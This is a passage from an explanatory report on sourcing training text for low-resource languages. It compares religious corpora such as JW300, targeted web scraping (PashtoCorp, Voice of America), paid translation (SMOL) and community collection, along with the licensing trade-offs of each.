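Withdrawing JW300 also did not remove the same website's pages from web crawls. The MADLAD-400 and FineWeb2 teams both found such pages in their data. A dataset builder who wants to respect the refusal has to filter these pages out by URL.

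### Religious text as a baseline or supplement

Research on Ghanaian languages shows how long reliance on religious sources can last. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 core studies, selected from 17,618 results of a July 2026 search of four databases. At least 12 relied on religious text, including nine that used parallel Bible data and two that used JW300. Most of the research concerned Twi, while most of Ghana's 73 living indigenous languages had almost none.

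In their review, Issaka and colleagues advise researchers to treat religious text as a baseline or supplement rather than the main resource, and to report how much of the training data comes from each domain. They recommend looking for news, government publications, social media and transcripts of oral traditions, because models trained mostly on scripture are unlikely to work well in health care, education or trade. They infer this from the nature of the texts and did not test it, but the experiments on everyday speech and translation are consistent with it.

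For a language with 900 religious documents and 100 others, scripture can't be just a supplement yet. A developer can train a first model on it as a baseline, then measure how much each batch of new text improves everyday use. Developers can report the mix of religious and other text for any corpus with little effort, and doing so helps explain differences between studies that otherwise look alike. Translation scores in the Ghanaian studies ranged from 4 to 81 BLEU, which the review attributes largely to inconsistent test translations, so the scores alone don't show which training data was better.

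### Collecting from known publishers

A builder can add text by collecting it directly from websites that publish in the language. For *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) wrote small programs to collect Pashto text from 32 websites, including those of international broadcasters and Afghan news outlets. Pashto has about 60 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Each program needs a start page, a rule for which links to follow, and the location of the article text on the page. Because it stays within the Pashto section of a site, it does not need a language identifier to find Pashto pages. Assembling the corpus took less than 24 hours on one computer.

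The result has 1.25 billion words, compared with about 54 million in the Pashto part of CC100 and 31 million in OSCAR's. The comparison overstates what targeted collection achieved, because 773 million of the words came from existing crawled datasets such as FineWeb2 and HPLT. The radio, news and blog sites supplied about 375 million, still about seven times as many as the Pashto part of CC100.

Even the total is probably too high. Rahman removed exact copies but not near-duplicates, and several of the source datasets draw on the same Common Crawl pages. The language check required only that 70% of a document's words be in the Arabic script, so Persian, Urdu and Arabic pages also pass.

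More text of the same kind brought little variety. News radio made up 36% of the documents but contributed only 0.9% of the distinct words, while PDF books and reports contributed 35% from just 0.6% of the documents. Some of those words may be errors from converting the PDFs, since every garbled word counts as a new one. Wikipedia also seemed unusually valuable. Without it, a model's score for recognising names fell from about 20% to 10%. However, the test sentences also came from Wikipedia, and Rahman ran that comparison only once.

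Continued training on part of the corpus made the multilingual model XLM-R better at predicting Pashto text. It did not help the model detect offensive social media posts, a kind of text the corpus lacks. To offset scripture, a builder therefore needs text that resembles the intended use, and a large amount of news may not be enough.

Targeted collection can also avoid disputes like the one over JW300. Palen-Michel and colleagues chose Voice of America because work by US government employees is in the public domain, and they removed articles licensed from news agencies. Their first release has 2.8 million articles in 44 languages. It has 7.6 million characters of Tigrinya, about 50 times as many as they counted in the Tigrinya Wikipedia. The method depends on a publisher already working in the language, though, and even then there may be few articles. In Bambara, where Voice of America had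 recently started broadcasting, they found one article, along with thousands of short captions and descriptions.

### Paying translators

Paid translation works for languages with no news site, as long as professional translators exist. *SMOL* covers 115 languages with 6.1 million translated words, an average of about 52,000 per language pair. This average is a little over a third as long as the Swahili New Testament and less than a quarter of the 240,000 words that would balance the invented corpus.

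Because every word costs money, Caswell and colleagues tried to choose the most informative English sentences. A program repeatedly picked the sentence with the largest share of words that were common but still missing from the collection. A researcher then chose among the best candidates, edited them and discarded nonsense. The resulting 863 sentences covered 5,519 different words. For longer texts, the team had a language model write 584 short documents on a wide range of subjects.

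They fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on these translations and an earlier list of translated words. Its average chrF score, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, rose from 35.6 to 39.4 out of 100 across 80 language pairs. Showing the original model ten well-chosen examples with each sentence raised the score to 37.7, so some of the benefit requires no training.

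Texts written in English and then translated cover the subjects that an English-speaking team or a language model thought of, and may leave out others that matter locally. Caswell and colleagues had worked with the translation agency for years and checked its work for copied machine translation, but they had no independent speakers to judge fluency in every language. They say the data would benefit from review by community members.

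### Community collection and control

Speakers can also collect text themselves. After losing JW300, Masakhane, a network of over 2,000 researchers, turned to data that communities create, such as Kencorpus, a collection of Kenyan languages started by three Kenyan universities. Issaka and colleagues describe one Twi team that gathered translations through online forms and trained a system on 25,421 sentence pairs, not far short of the number of verses in a Bible. In such projects, speakers can choose everyday subjects and correct mistakes that an outside agency would miss. But the projects rely on volunteers' time, and the review found that few Ghanaian studies released their data, so later teams had to repeat much of the work.

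| Route | Example | Size | Main cost | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping known websites | PashtoCorp | 1.25 billion words, including crawled datasets | Under a day on one computer, plus setting up 32 scrapers | The person who builds it, within each website's terms |
| Public-domain news | Multilingual Open Text | 2.8 million articles in 44 languages | Writing and maintaining the scraper | Anyone, with credit to the builders |
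| Paid translation | *SMOL* | About 52,000 words per language pair | Translators' fees | The company that pays chooses the texts |
| Community collection | Kencorpus, Masakhane | Varies by project | Speakers' time and coordination | The community at first, then whoever the licence allows |

A community can lose control of a text as soon as it publishes it. Okorie and Marivate describe a Masakhane project that collected text and speech in East African languages, including donated recordings. The project's licence allows commercial use if users give credit and share adapted datasets on the same terms. A company could therefore build a product from the recordings and sell it to the people who donated them.

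A licence that waives all rights lets anyone use the data without naming its source. One that forbids commercial use prevents local companies from using the text, and it is hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely tell which data went into a model. A requirement to share adapted datasets may put off businesses that would otherwise invest in improving them. Okorie and Marivate suggest that communities add their own terms to existing open licences, since contracts are quicker to change than copyright law. They also want funders and dataset builders to distinguish between the people involved, because a researcher who needs data, a broadcaster that hopes to sell its archive and a villager who donates a recording may each want a different licence.
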